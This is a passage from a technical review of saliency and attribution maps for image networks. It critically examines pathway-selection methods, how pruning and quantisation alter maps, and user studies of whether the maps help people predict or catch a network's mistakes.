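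But both also give b a contribution of zero, although removing b alone would raise the output from 1 to 2. The gradient for b is zero because h is inactive. Integrated Gradients also gives zero because a and b grow together along its path, so b stays larger than a and h stays inactive. The selected pathway can therefore include the units that produced the score but omit those that kept it from being higher.

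To turn a pathway into a map, Khakzar and colleagues freeze every neuron outside the pathway at its original value and calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. The frozen neurons pass no gradient back. Because they keep their values, the output stays the same and no inactive neuron becomes active. Khakzar and colleagues prove that the resulting network is linear in a small region around the photograph, so its gradient is constant there.

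For example, suppose the score is u + v, where u = 5p and v = ReLU(20q − 9.9), and the two pixels are p = 1 and q = 0.5. Then u contributes 5 and v only 0.1, but the plain gradient is 5 for p and 20 for q. If the pathway contains only u, v is frozen at 0.1 and the gradient becomes 5 for p and 0 for q. The new gradient map better reflects where the present score comes from, but it is worse at predicting the effect of small changes, since raising q to 0.6 would add 2 to the score.

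The table compares the maps on ROAR and on a test that removes pixels from the original network's input image, starting with the least important. Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs. Lower values are better throughout.

| Map | ROAR, CIFAR-10 | ROAR, Birdsnap | Least important first, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 | 0.046 |
| Integrated Gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 | 0.041 |
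| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 | 0.009 |
| Pathway chosen by PruneGrad's estimate | 0.580 | 0.117 | 0.010 |
| Pathway chosen by Integrated Gradients | 0.574 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| The same pathway, with a smoothed map | 0.524 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

The pathway maps did much better than the plain gradient and about as well as Grad-CAM, with finer detail. These results are at best indirect evidence that the selected neurons correspond to critical features of the image, though Khakzar and colleagues take them as confirmation. Smoothing the map improved every score without changing the pathway, so the scores partly reflect the map's shape.

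### Selecting by information or by causal effect

NeuCEPT selects neurons by how much they reveal about the output. Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, object that a routing path may not preserve the mechanism of the original network. They leave the network intact and record its activations on many images of one class. In each layer l, they look for the set S with the highest mutual information I with the set already chosen in the next layer:

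Sₗ = the set S that maximises I(activations of S; activations of Sₗ₊₁)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The ideal set is a Markov blanket, the smallest set of neurons that, once known, leaves the rest of the layer with no further information about the network's answer. Finding it exactly is impractical, so NeuCEPT approximates it with a statistical method that limits the share of wrongly selected neurons. It then groups the images by the activations of the selected neurons and takes each group to reflect a different mechanism behind the same answer.

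To test this, Vu and colleagues trained a small CNN to recognise the ten digits and then retrained it to answer only "even" or "odd". They expected it to keep separate mechanisms for the five digits behind each answer. NeuCEPT's groups matched the digits best when there were five groups, and matched them less well in a network that had never learned the separate digits. The results were less clear for a VGG network that distinguished animals from objects.

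A unit can still carry information that the network doesn't use. Suppose unit v always equals 2u but has a weight of zero in the next layer. Knowing v then reveals everything that u contributes, but changing v would not affect the network's output.

C-SWAP measures the effect of removing units directly. Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, cut a unit's connections to the next layer and record the probability of the correct class before (p) and after (p*), for 128 images per class. The unit's causal effect is the average relative change:

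ξ = average of (p* − p)/p

A statistical test for each class then checks whether the change is larger than chance would explain, at the 5% level.

| Type of unit | Significant change | Average effect ξ |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | In at least one class | Negative: removal hurts |
| Detrimental | In at least one class | Positive: removal helps |
| Neutral | In no class | Any |

In ResNet-50, about 65% of the units were critical, 27% neutral and 7% detrimental. In ResNet-18 the shares were 76%, 1% and 22%, and in a vision transformer they were 45%, 32% and 23%.

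These labels are less definite than they sound. With ten classes, a unit with no real effect has about a 40% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the tests are independent). Bauvin and colleagues accept some false positives to avoid discarding units that matter to only one class. Relative changes also give great weight to images on which the network was unsure. If removing a unit lowers one probability from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises another from 0.1 to 0.2, the relative changes are −0.25 and +1, and their average is positive. The unit could therefore count as detrimental even though the larger absolute change was a decrease.

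C-SWAP also removes neutral and detrimental units as it goes, so each label describes a unit's effect in a partly pruned network. If u and v are perfect backups for each other, C-SWAP labels whichever it tests first as neutral and removes it, which makes the other critical. Bauvin and colleagues report that the order of testing within a layer hardly affected accuracy, but this does not show that the labels are stable, because accuracy would be the same whichever backup survived. The labels are useful for deciding what to prune, but they describe average effects over many images rather than the units behind one decision.

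### How to test whether the network used the selected units

The most direct test is to remove the selected units from the original network and leave the others in place. In the example with the revived unit, removing a and h leaves the output at 1, while removing g reduces it to 0. The test therefore correctly shows that a and h are not the source of the output.

Wang and colleagues ran such a test on VGG-16. Removing the 1% of selected channels with the largest gates, only 0.13% of all channels, lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points. This is much better evidence that the network uses these channels than showing that the selected channels can reproduce the prediction. However, both of their removal orders used only selected channels, so the results do not show how much accuracy would fall if the same number of other channels were removed. A fair control would remove random channels that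 were about equally active from the same layers, because removing inactive channels changes nothing.

Removing a unit can also activate units that were originally inactive. Suppose the output is g + r, where g = 1 and r = ReLU(1 − g). The original output comes entirely from g, but removing g raises r from 0 to 1, so the output stays at 1. Holding r at 0 during the test makes the output fall to 0, which shows g's contribution. A good test should therefore hold originally inactive units at 0.

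A large drop compared with the control would show that the network used the selected set on that photograph. If there were no drop, the network could still have used the set, because another active unit might supply the same evidence. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports this pattern in a transformer that predicts the next word of short stories. For some prompts, a small set of neurons reproduced the prediction, but removing them left much of the predicted word's probability intact.

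The result should also hold for more than one replacement value and more than one version of the image. Hadad and colleagues use verification software to prove that the output of a selected part of a vision network stays close to the full network's output throughout a range of small image changes, or of values for the removed units. Parts selected using sampled images alone could lose this agreement after tiny changes. Such a proof shows that the selected part is reliably sufficient, but showing that the original network depended on it still requires the removal test.

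## What pruning a network does to its explanations

Engineers usually prune a network to make it smaller and faster, not to explain one decision. They then use the pruned network, so anyone who wants to understand its decisions has to draw maps from it. Studies of these maps often confuse stability, which is whether the pruned network's map matches the original's, with faithfulness, which is whether the map shows what the pruned network uses. A faithful map can be unstable, as it was when pruning turned max(a, b) into a and the correct map moved entirely onto the first patch.

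Both questions matter, but to different people. A hospital that approved a network after inspecting its maps needs those maps to remain stable after pruning, because a changed map may mean that the inspection no longer applies. A doctor who wants to know why the pruned network called a mole malignant needs a map that is faithful to that network, regardless of what the original network would have used.

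### Maps that move off the object

Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, found that compressing a network can change its attribution maps even when the predicted class stays correct. They trained VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, removed the 20% of weights closest to zero, and fine-tuned the rest. They did this 16 times, which removed about 97% of the weights. In separate tests, they removed 70% of the channels in a single step and used distillation, which trains a small new network to reproduce the outputs of a large one.

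They then drew Grad-CAM maps for the images that each network classified correctly, and scored the maps with the pointing game. The share of hits, or point accuracy, was 80.2% for the original network. It fell to 75.4% when they removed single weights, to 75.3% when they removed channels, and to 67.3% for the smallest distilled network. Park and colleagues conclude that compressed networks classify images correctly but rely on the wrong regions, because their limited capacity forces them to use shortcuts.

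Pruning changed the maps but did not necessarily make them wrong, since the pruned network may recognise a bus partly by the road. To test this, someone would have to cover the bus in the input of both networks and compare how far the scores fall, as Han and Kim did with the heart's ventricle.

The effect also depends on the photographs. When Park and colleagues removed 60% of the weights from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, point accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.2%, and with 90% removed it was still 90.4%. They suspect that ImageNet is easier because most of its photographs have one object in the middle.

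In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) also saw Grad-CAM maps drift onto the background. They pruned a ResNet that identifies bird species and an Inception network that classifies skin lesions, removing 10% of the remaining weights in each of 15 rounds. With 23% of the weights left, the map for a rusty blackbird covered some of the background as well as the bird. They judged this by eye. The bird network's accuracy had already fallen from 84.8% to 48% when about 28% of the weights remained. A network that is wrong about half the time may well be using the background, so the new map may be correct.

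Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, found nearly the opposite for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. As pruning reduced the networks' accuracy, the overlap between maps and outlined objects stayed level or rose. In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, first as "sturgeon", then "chameleon", then "Komodo dragon", while the maps came to emphasise the scales and the net around the fish. Overlap does not measure most of this shift in the maps, because the scales lie inside the fish's outline.

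### Training the pruned network to keep its old maps

Park and colleagues treated the drift as a fault and added a term to the fine-tuning that penalises it:

loss = classification error + β × ‖M_p/‖M_p‖ − M_o/‖M_o‖‖

M_o is the original network's Grad-CAM map, M_p is the pruned network's, the double bars stand for a map's length as a vector, and β is 50. Suppose each map has only two positions, with values 3 and 4 in the original network and 4 and 3 in the pruned one. Both maps have length 5, and dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the penalty before multiplying by β is about 0.28. Doubling every value in one map would not change the penalty, because it depends only on the relative values within each map.

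| VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC | Mean average precision | Point accuracy | Similarity to the original maps (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.8 | 80.2 | 1 |
| 97% of weights removed | 87.4 | 75.4 | 0.79 |
| The same, with matching | 89.8 | 79.9 | 0.91 |
| Distilled, one eighth of the channels | 76.9 | 67.3 | 0.56 |
| The same, with matching | 80.1 | 79.6 | 0.81 |

Matching the original map also improved the predictions, presumably because that map gives a small network information about where the evidence is in the image. The increase in similarity between the maps is less informative because the training directly rewarded it. Grad-CAM does not necessarily show how much each position contributes to VGG-16's score, so the map could also return to the object without an equal change in what the score depends on.

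Maps that the training did not reward are a better check. In the distilled network, matching raised the point accuracy of LRP from 53.4% to 64.1%, close to the original network's 65.5%. Matching had therefore also changed something inside the network. But LRP was used with α = 1 and β = 0, which gives almost the same map for every class on VGG-16. The result suggests that the convolutional layers responded more strongly to the object, but it is only weak evidence of how the network chose between classes.

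Park and colleagues also ran a ROAR test on distilled networks. Maps from the network distilled with matching did almost as well as the original network's, and all the Grad-CAM maps did better than a random ranking. But ROAR tests a newly trained classifier, so a map copied from a good original network would pass even if the small network didn't use the marked pixels.

Matching makes sense if the goal is for the small network to behave like the large one. But it could hide a shortcut from an auditor, which is also a risk of Akter and colleagues' training for consistent maps.

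### Which maps people preferred

Weber, Merkle and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, asked people to judge. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and pruned its convolutional layers by the size of the weights, retraining the network after each step. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave 37,500 answers in total. (The paper gives 7,500 answers for the last of its three experiments, but 2,500 tasks with five answers each make 12,500, which is also the number needed to reach the total.)

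In a preliminary study, people saw two Grad-CAM heatmaps of the same photograph from two networks and chose the more reasonable one. Of those who had a preference, 53.4% chose the heatmap from the network with half its weights removed over the original network's. When the pruned network had lost 97% of its weights, 52.9% preferred the original's heatmap. A larger experiment used a five-point scale from −2 ("clearly less reasonable") to +2 ("clearly more reasonable"). In the last experiment, people saw only the top 10% of the pixels and were asked to name the object.

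| Weights removed | Average rating | People who named the object |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.017 | 85.8% |
| 50% | 0.007 | 86.4% |
| 75% | −0.006 | 82.1% |
| 87.5% | 0.015 | 81.2% |
| 97% | not tested | 81.3% |

Weber and colleagues see a "sweet spot" at 50% sparsity, where the maps, the human answers and the network's own accuracy all improved, but the evidence for it is thin. The ratings were highest at 87.5%, not 50%, and the best and worst networks differed by 0.03 on a scale four points wide. The raters hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.09). In the naming task, the advantage at 50% was 14 more correct answers out of 2,500. The share of correct answers changed more at higher sparsity, falling by about four percentage points, but the change varied a lot between classes. With 75% of the weights removed, it fell from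 88% to 71% for parachutes and rose from 90% to 96% for dogs.

Ratings measure how plausible a map looks, and the naming task measures whether the visible pixels show the object, so even a large effect would not have been evidence about faithfulness. In a photograph of someone using a chainsaw, the original network's top pixels showed the person's pose and a tree, and only one of five people named the saw. At 75% sparsity, the top pixels showed the saw, and all five named it. If the original network did use the pose, its map was faithful but scored worse.

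### Units and concepts after pruning

Pruning might change the clues a network uses even if its maps still highlight the same regions. In 2019, Frankle and Bau applied Network Dissection to a pruned ResNet-50. According to *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (Suwal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025), they found that heavy pruning preserves most of the concepts that people recognise. Ghosh and Batmanghelich object that this does not show whether the network still uses the same concepts to tell classes apart.

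They therefore trained a simple classifier to predict the class from concepts they read from the network's late activations, such as the colour of a bird's breast, and listed the three concepts with the largest weights. For the house sparrow, the original network's list was a grey breast, black upperparts and a brown primary colour. With 23% of the network's weights left, the list was a grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill. For malignant skin lesions, the heavily pruned network's list included a typical pigment network, which is not a clinical sign of malignancy.

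Pruning may not have caused all of this reshuffling. Many bird features nearly always occur together, so a classifier can swap one for another with little loss of accuracy, and Caraker and colleagues' theorem about correlated features shows why such rankings are unstable. The lists had already changed after the first round of pruning, which left 90% of the weights. Two unpruned networks trained from different random starts might also produce different lists, but the study does not include that comparison.

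Suwal and colleagues used CRAFT to extract ten concepts for the class "parachute" from a ResNet-18 trained on Imagenette. In the unpruned network, the most important concept was brightly coloured canopies against a blue sky, and a similar concept was present at 10% and 20% sparsity. From 30% on, the concepts began to mix canopies with water, fabric folds and unrelated textures. At 70%, most were mixed or irrelevant, although the network was still as accurate as before. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from visual inspection of a single class. CRAFT also computes a new set of concepts for each network, so mixed concepts may mean that ten concepts are no longer enough to describe the activations well, rather than that the network no longer distinguishes these features.

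In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, Von Rad and Seuffert (2024) looked at single units instead. They pruned GoogLeNet in several ways and scored its units with the Mechanistic Interpretability Score, which is high when the images that activate a unit look alike. They report no significant relationship between this score and the pruning rate (correlation 0.092). Networks whose accuracy had fallen to 0.1%, equivalent to guessing among 1,000 classes, could still score highly, much as an untrained ResNet-50 had scored well above chance.

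Even if the correlation is near zero, the score could still be best at an intermediate level of pruning, because correlation measures only a steady rise or fall. If the score were 0.70 without pruning, 0.74 at 40% and 0.70 again at 80%, the correlation would be exactly zero.

### Do maps improve at mild sparsity?

The ImageNette study by Suwal and colleagues is one of the few to test the maps by removing pixels from the pruned network's own input. After each round of pruning, they reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained the network. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86% at every sparsity level up to 70%. They then applied ROAD, which fills in removed pixels using the surrounding ones, and summarised the fall in accuracy by its AOPC.

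| | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Importance most concentrated on few pixels | Near 10% sparsity | Near 20% |
| Fall in accuracy under ROAD greatest | At 20% | At 50–70% |
| Maps look sharpest | At 10–30% | At 10–30% |

For Integrated Gradients, the best-looking maps and those that scored highest in the removal test came from different networks. At 50–70% sparsity, removal scores peaked, but background noise returned to the maps. The study's results therefore give little support to the idea that pruning improves maps by making them look more human.

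A steeper fall in accuracy does not have to come from a better map. Pruning may simply make a network more sensitive to missing pixels, whichever ones they are. Suppose that someone removes a fifth of the pixels from the inputs of two networks:

| | Intact images | Top pixels removed | Random pixels removed | Advantage over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 98% | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
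| Pruned | 95% | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

The pruned network loses 35 points and the unpruned one 18, yet the two maps are equally good at finding pixels that matter more than average. Testing a random pixel order in each network would distinguish between the two explanations. Suwal and colleagues instead compare the pruned networks' curves with the unpruned network's curve.

The same problem affects a larger set of traffic-sign experiments in *Smaller is Better*, by Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025). They removed 10–20% of the weights of a VGG-16, before or after training, with and without fine-tuning. On American signs (the LISA dataset), ROAD curves fell faster for nearly all the pruned networks than for the unpruned one. On German signs (GTSRB), the curves overlapped. The pruned networks were two to six points less accurate on LISA and mostly just as accurate on GTSRB, as one would expect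 if the steeper curves came from weaker networks.

Results for a ResNet-18 complicate this explanation. On LISA, the unpruned network's ROAD curve was almost flat. The pruned networks' curves were generally steeper, even for some networks that were slightly more accurate than the original. Suwal and colleagues take the flat curve to mean that the unpruned network's maps are unfaithful. It could also mean that the network recognises a sign from whichever parts remain, as with max(a, b). In that case, accuracy would not fall quickly whichever map was used to choose the pixels to remove.

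According to the traffic-sign study, pruning also makes maps sparser, but its measurements contradict this. When VGG-16 was pruned after training, the Gini index changed by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 (importance spread evenly) to 1 (all importance on a single pixel). The example maps do look cleaner after pruning, but this must be because of where the bright pixels are, not how few there are.

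Cassano and colleagues pruned two CNNs trained on ImageNet and scored their Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients maps by relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy. For an object that covers 100 pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the map's top 100 pixels that lie on it. They report that the networks' accuracy and the map scores rose together at 15% sparsity for ResNet-18 and 25.8% for ResNet-50. (They describe removing a fifth of the remaining weights at each step, which would give 20% and then 36%, so the reported figures are probably based on a different count of the weights.) Both scores measure overlap with the object, so they don't establish whether the maps became more faithful.

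The two transformers in the study behaved differently. SwinV2 had a partial sweet spot at 50%, and ViT-B/32 had none.

### More training or fewer weights?

Most of these studies train the network further after pruning it, so the pruned network has had more training than the original. Cassano and colleagues repeat the whole learning-rate schedule after every pruning step, so their ResNet-18 had been through it at least twice by the first sweet spot. The extra training might have produced the improvement without any pruning.

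Von Rad and Seuffert tested how much extra training helps without pruning, but only for accuracy. They trained an unpruned GoogLeNet for 50 more epochs (passes through the data), and it reached 72.1%, compared with 72.3% for their best pruned network. A network with 80% of its weights removed reached 70.5%, which they count as a gain of 0.2 points, so the original must have been at about 70.3%. Extra training alone therefore explains about 1.8 of the 2 points that the best pruned network gained, although they describe its effect as minor. If the maps improve for the same reason, the sweet spots are mostly an effect of training.

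The traffic-sign networks that Suwal and colleagues pruned without fine-tuning also had steeper curves on LISA, so further training cannot explain that result, though fragility still can. They also describe work by Tan (2024), who removed the least important neurons without retraining. The predictions did not change, but the explanations could still collapse.

A gradient can change in this way because a unit may contribute little to the score and still react strongly to small changes. In the earlier example, where u contributed 5 to the score and v only 0.1, pruning v would lower the score from 5.1 to 5 but remove the larger gradient. The gradient maps before and after pruning would look nothing alike, though each would be correct for its own network.

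### Why the gradients vanish at 95% sparsity

Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, tested both stability and faithfulness. They trained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays and on photographs of skin lesions, and applied four kinds of pruning at levels from 0% to 95% in steps of five points. With three random seeds each, this made 960 configurations.

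Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. SNIP scores each weight θ by |θ × ∂L/∂θ|, its estimated effect on the training loss L. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 5 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.005. If only one can stay, SNIP keeps the first and magnitude pruning keeps the second. GraSP is designed to preserve the gradients that drive further training. Random pruning removes weights at random.

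Khalid and colleagues measured stability as the IoU between the top 20% of pixels in the original network's Grad-CAM map and the top 20% in the pruned network's. Two random sets of that size would score about 0.11, since they would share 4% of the image and together cover 36%. To measure faithfulness, they computed an AOPC from the relative fall in the predicted probability.

| Pruning | Stability | AOPC |
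|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Almost perfect at low sparsity, then a sudden collapse | The same pattern |
| SNIP | Declines slowly | Roughly level up to 95% |
| GraSP | Drops at once, then levels off | Roughly level up to 95% |
| Random | Drops quickly and stays low | Close to zero soon after pruning starts |

GraSP shows most clearly that a pruned network's maps can differ from the original's and still mark regions that affect its prediction. Its maps diverged from the original's immediately, but masking the regions they marked continued to lower the probability. Accuracy fell earliest for rare diseases, while neither measure of the maps depended consistently on how common a disease was. A stable map therefore does not guarantee that the network can still recognise a rare disease.

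Khalid and colleagues conclude that pruning methods informed by gradients preserve explanations better than the others. Their experiment can't support this, because they trained the SNIP and GraSP networks after pruning but not the ones pruned by magnitude or at random. They acknowledge this difference in their methods section but not in their conclusions. Other results suggest that training matters more than the choice of pruning method. Park and colleagues removed 97% of the weights by magnitude, fine-tuning after every round, and the Grad-CAM maps still peaked inside the object in 75% of the images.

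To explain the collapse, Khalid and colleagues measured how many of the gradients used by Grad-CAM, and how many activations, were close to zero (below 0.0001 for gradients and 0.01 for activations). These are the results for ResNet-50 on chest X-rays at 95% sparsity.

| Pruning | Training after pruning | Gradients near zero | Activations near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.2% | 58.4% |
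| SNIP | Yes | 30.0% | 48.7% |
| GraSP | Yes | 76.3% | 55.7% |
| Magnitude | No | 100.0% | 3.4% |
| Random | No | 96.5% | 32.1% |

Magnitude pruning eliminated the gradients while the units stayed active, which the paper presents as a plausible mechanism for the blank and diffuse maps. ResNet-50 ends in pooling and one linear layer, so the gradient of a class's logit with respect to channel k's activation is wₖ/49 at every position of every image, where wₖ is the channel's weight for that class. A gradient below 0.0001 therefore means a weight below 0.0049.

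The random pruning result fits this reading. Random pruning sets about 95% of these weights to zero. Of the remaining 5%, about 29.2% should be small anyway, as in the unpruned network. The total is 95% + 0.05 × 29.2% = 96.5%, which matches the table. For the skin photographs, the same calculation gives 96.4%, and the measured share was 96.2%.

The 100% for magnitude pruning almost certainly means that the pruning removed practically the whole last layer. Khalid and colleagues used one threshold for the entire network, and the last layer's weights all fell below it. Without those weights, each logit equals its bias, so no part of the image affects the score and a blank map is the right explanation.

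The AOPC of any map must also fall to about zero in such a network. If the probability is 0.2 with the image intact and 0.2 with half of it masked, the relative fall is (0.2 − 0.2)/0.2 = 0. The low score reflects the classifier's failure and does not show that Grad-CAM has become unfaithful.

Magnitude pruning also reduced the share of activations near zero from 58% to 3%. Units that had responded to particular patterns now responded almost everywhere, so they may have stopped distinguishing between images.

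The collapse therefore results partly from how the network was pruned, and an engineer could avoid it by leaving the last layer unpruned or retraining the network. Weber and colleagues pruned only convolutional layers, which left the last layer intact, and they also retrained the network.

### Different maps, similar deletion scores

Quantisation shrinks a network by storing each weight with fewer bits, without removing any weights. An 8-bit weight can take only 256 different values, and a 4-bit weight only 16. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, quantised five CNNs without retraining them, so the effects of compression were not mixed with those of extra training. The networks distinguished pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles.

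They measured the correlation between the maps before and after quantisation. They also ran deletion and insertion tests on each version and subtracted the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. A larger difference should mean a more faithful map. The table compares the original networks with their 4-bit versions.

| Network | Grad-CAM: correlation | Grad-CAM: gap | LIME: correlation | LIME: gap |
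|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.37 → 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| VGG19 | 0.96 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.43 → 0.34 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.75 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.13 |
| ResNet18 | 0.72 | 0.26 → 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.09 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.59 | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.16 → 0.14 |

Pruning made the LIME maps of EfficientNet-B0 almost unrecognizable but hardly changed their gap. It changed the LIME maps of VGG19 much less, but their gap shrank by a fifth. A map's similarity to the original was therefore a poor guide to how well it did in the tests. Rabbi and colleagues rightly conclude that a user has to decide whether the explanation should describe the original network or the compressed one.

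The steady gaps are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they seem. The deletion test fills pixels with black and the insertion test starts from a blurred image, so even a random order could produce a gap. Some LIME maps may have been little better than random even before quantisation, when the gap for MobileNetV2 was only 0.06. A map that is mostly noise would probably correlate poorly with the one produced after quantisation.

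Rabbi and colleagues also looked at the images that the original network classified correctly and the quantised one did not. They found that the two versions' Grad-CAM maps for these images correlated negatively on average, down to −0.63, and infer that the quantised network used different visual evidence. A simpler explanation may be that the maps show evidence for different classes. There are only two classes, so if each map explains its own network's answer, one shows the evidence for "pizza" and the other the evidence for "steak". A tiny shift in the scores could change the answer, and the maps would then highlight opposite regions even though the network processed the image almost exactly as before.

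Pruned networks with other tasks also kept their scores in removal tests. In *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues pruned CNNs that label every pixel of a scene and estimate its depth or the direction its surfaces face. They removed patches of the image in the order given by Grad-CAM and measured the change in the output. The scores stayed fairly level up to about 75–90% sparsity, and mostly declined where the networks got worse at their tasks. Pruning single weights appeared safer than pruning whole units, but each network had its own pruning method, so the difference may come from the network.

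### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each study measured and how much training the networks had received.

| Study | Training after pruning | Equally trained unpruned network | Main test of the maps or units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Yes | None reported | Overlap with objects, similarity to old maps |
| Weber and colleagues | Yes | None reported | Ratings and naming |
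| Ghosh and Batmanghelich | Yes | None reported | Inspection by eye, top concepts |
| Von Rad and Seuffert | In most networks | Yes, for accuracy only | Similarity of the images that activate a unit |
| Cassano and colleagues | Yes | None reported | Overlap with objects |
| Suwal and colleagues (ImageNette) | Yes, from the original starting values | Roughly, since the weights start afresh | ROAD |
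| Suwal and colleagues (traffic signs) | In some versions | Yes, where no fine-tuning followed | ROAD |
| Khalid and colleagues | SNIP and GraSP only | Yes | Similarity to old maps, AOPC |

Studies that find pruning distorts maps mainly compare them with the original network's maps or with outlined objects, often at high sparsity. Those that find pruning improves maps rely on ratings, overlap and removal tests at mild sparsity, mostly after further training. These results are compatible, because a map can differ from the original network's and still mark what the pruned network uses.

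Studies also differ in what they call "mild" and "heavy" pruning. Weber and colleagues count removing half the weights as mild, while Suwal and colleagues see concepts blur from 30%. The percentage removed is a poor measure of how much a network has changed, which also depends on how many weights it could spare and whether it was retrained afterwards. Accuracy is a rough guide to the damage, and the worst maps in these studies generally came from networks that no longer classified well.

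Studies of stability need another control, a second unpruned network trained from a different random start. If the maps of the two unpruned networks shared 60% of their marked area, and a pruned and retrained network shared 55% with the original, most of the change would come from ordinary variation between training runs rather than from pruning. Khalid and colleagues trained their networks with three seeds, so they could make this comparison without training anything new. It would also be fairer to SNIP and GraSP, whose networks come from separate training runs, whereas a lightly magnitude-pruned network is the original with a few small weights missing and is almost certain to give the same map.

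## Studies of what people learn from the maps

People may learn nothing from a faithful map if they can't work out what the marked pixels imply, and an unfaithful map can make them more confident. User studies measure these effects, but they test the map, its display and the viewer's own knowledge all at once, so their results don't prove whether a map is faithful.

### Liking a map and learning from it

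Some studies collect only ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated on a five-point scale whether gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists judged five maps from a network that diagnoses a muscle disease, and most saw little diagnostic value in them. Such ratings, like those of maps from pruned networks, cannot be checked against a right answer, and a student who trusts a classification more after seeing a map may be trusting a wrong one.

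Other studies set a task with a right answer, such as predicting the network's output or spotting its mistakes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used photographs with captions and networks that relied much more on the picture than on the caption. Fifty people looked at the maps and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

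*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies that measured performance. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 55% found that maps improved performance, 30% found that they worsened it, and 70% found no effect. A study could count more than once if its results varied between conditions. Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias in the network, and rarely helped people classify images themselves.

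### Predicting what the network will do

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested 64 people with a technical background. Participants predicted whether VGG-16 would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs, after seeing the network's results on 12 similar examples. Half of them also saw LRP maps of the examples, made with α = 2 and β = 1. Those with maps were right 60.7% of the time and the others 55.1% (p = 0.045). Whether participants saw the maps explained about 6% of the variation in their scores.

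Both groups scored below the 71% that someone would have scored by always answering "yes". The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, and four of those reports were wrong.

The gain seems to have come almost entirely from photographs that the network got wrong. When the network missed an animal, 37% of participants' predictions were right overall. The figure was apparently 44% for people with maps, which implies about 30% for those without. On photographs that the network classified correctly, the maps made practically no difference. The gain on missed animals is encouraging, but it comes from only four photographs.

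The maps also changed what people looked for. Among participants who saw maps, 84% of the features they thought the network used were things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 55% in the group without maps. A map cannot highlight overall contrast or brightness, so the maps may have drawn attention away from those properties.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, gathered data from 1,150 people for a stricter version of this test. Participants studied five photographs with the network's answers and, in most groups, maps. They then predicted the answers for seven new photographs without any maps, and repeated this twice. The measure of usefulness is:

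utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

About 240 people passed the checks for each of three tasks. In each task, one group saw maps that did not depend on the network and marked whatever stood out in the photograph.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
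| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky network relied on the background instead of the animal. People who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 82% of its answers, compared with 62% for those without maps. A map's usefulness in this task is some evidence that it is faithful, because a map that marked the animals would have misled people. The type of map explained about 9% of the variation in scores for huskies and 4% for leaves, and no method helped with the foxes.

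Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show where to look but not what matters there. If a map marks a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape or colour mattered to the network. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But this pattern comes largely from comparing three tasks that also differ in other ways.

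### Spotting the network's mistakes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw maps for four unnamed classes and picked the class they thought was correct and the class they thought the network had predicted. The table covers bird photographs. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions.

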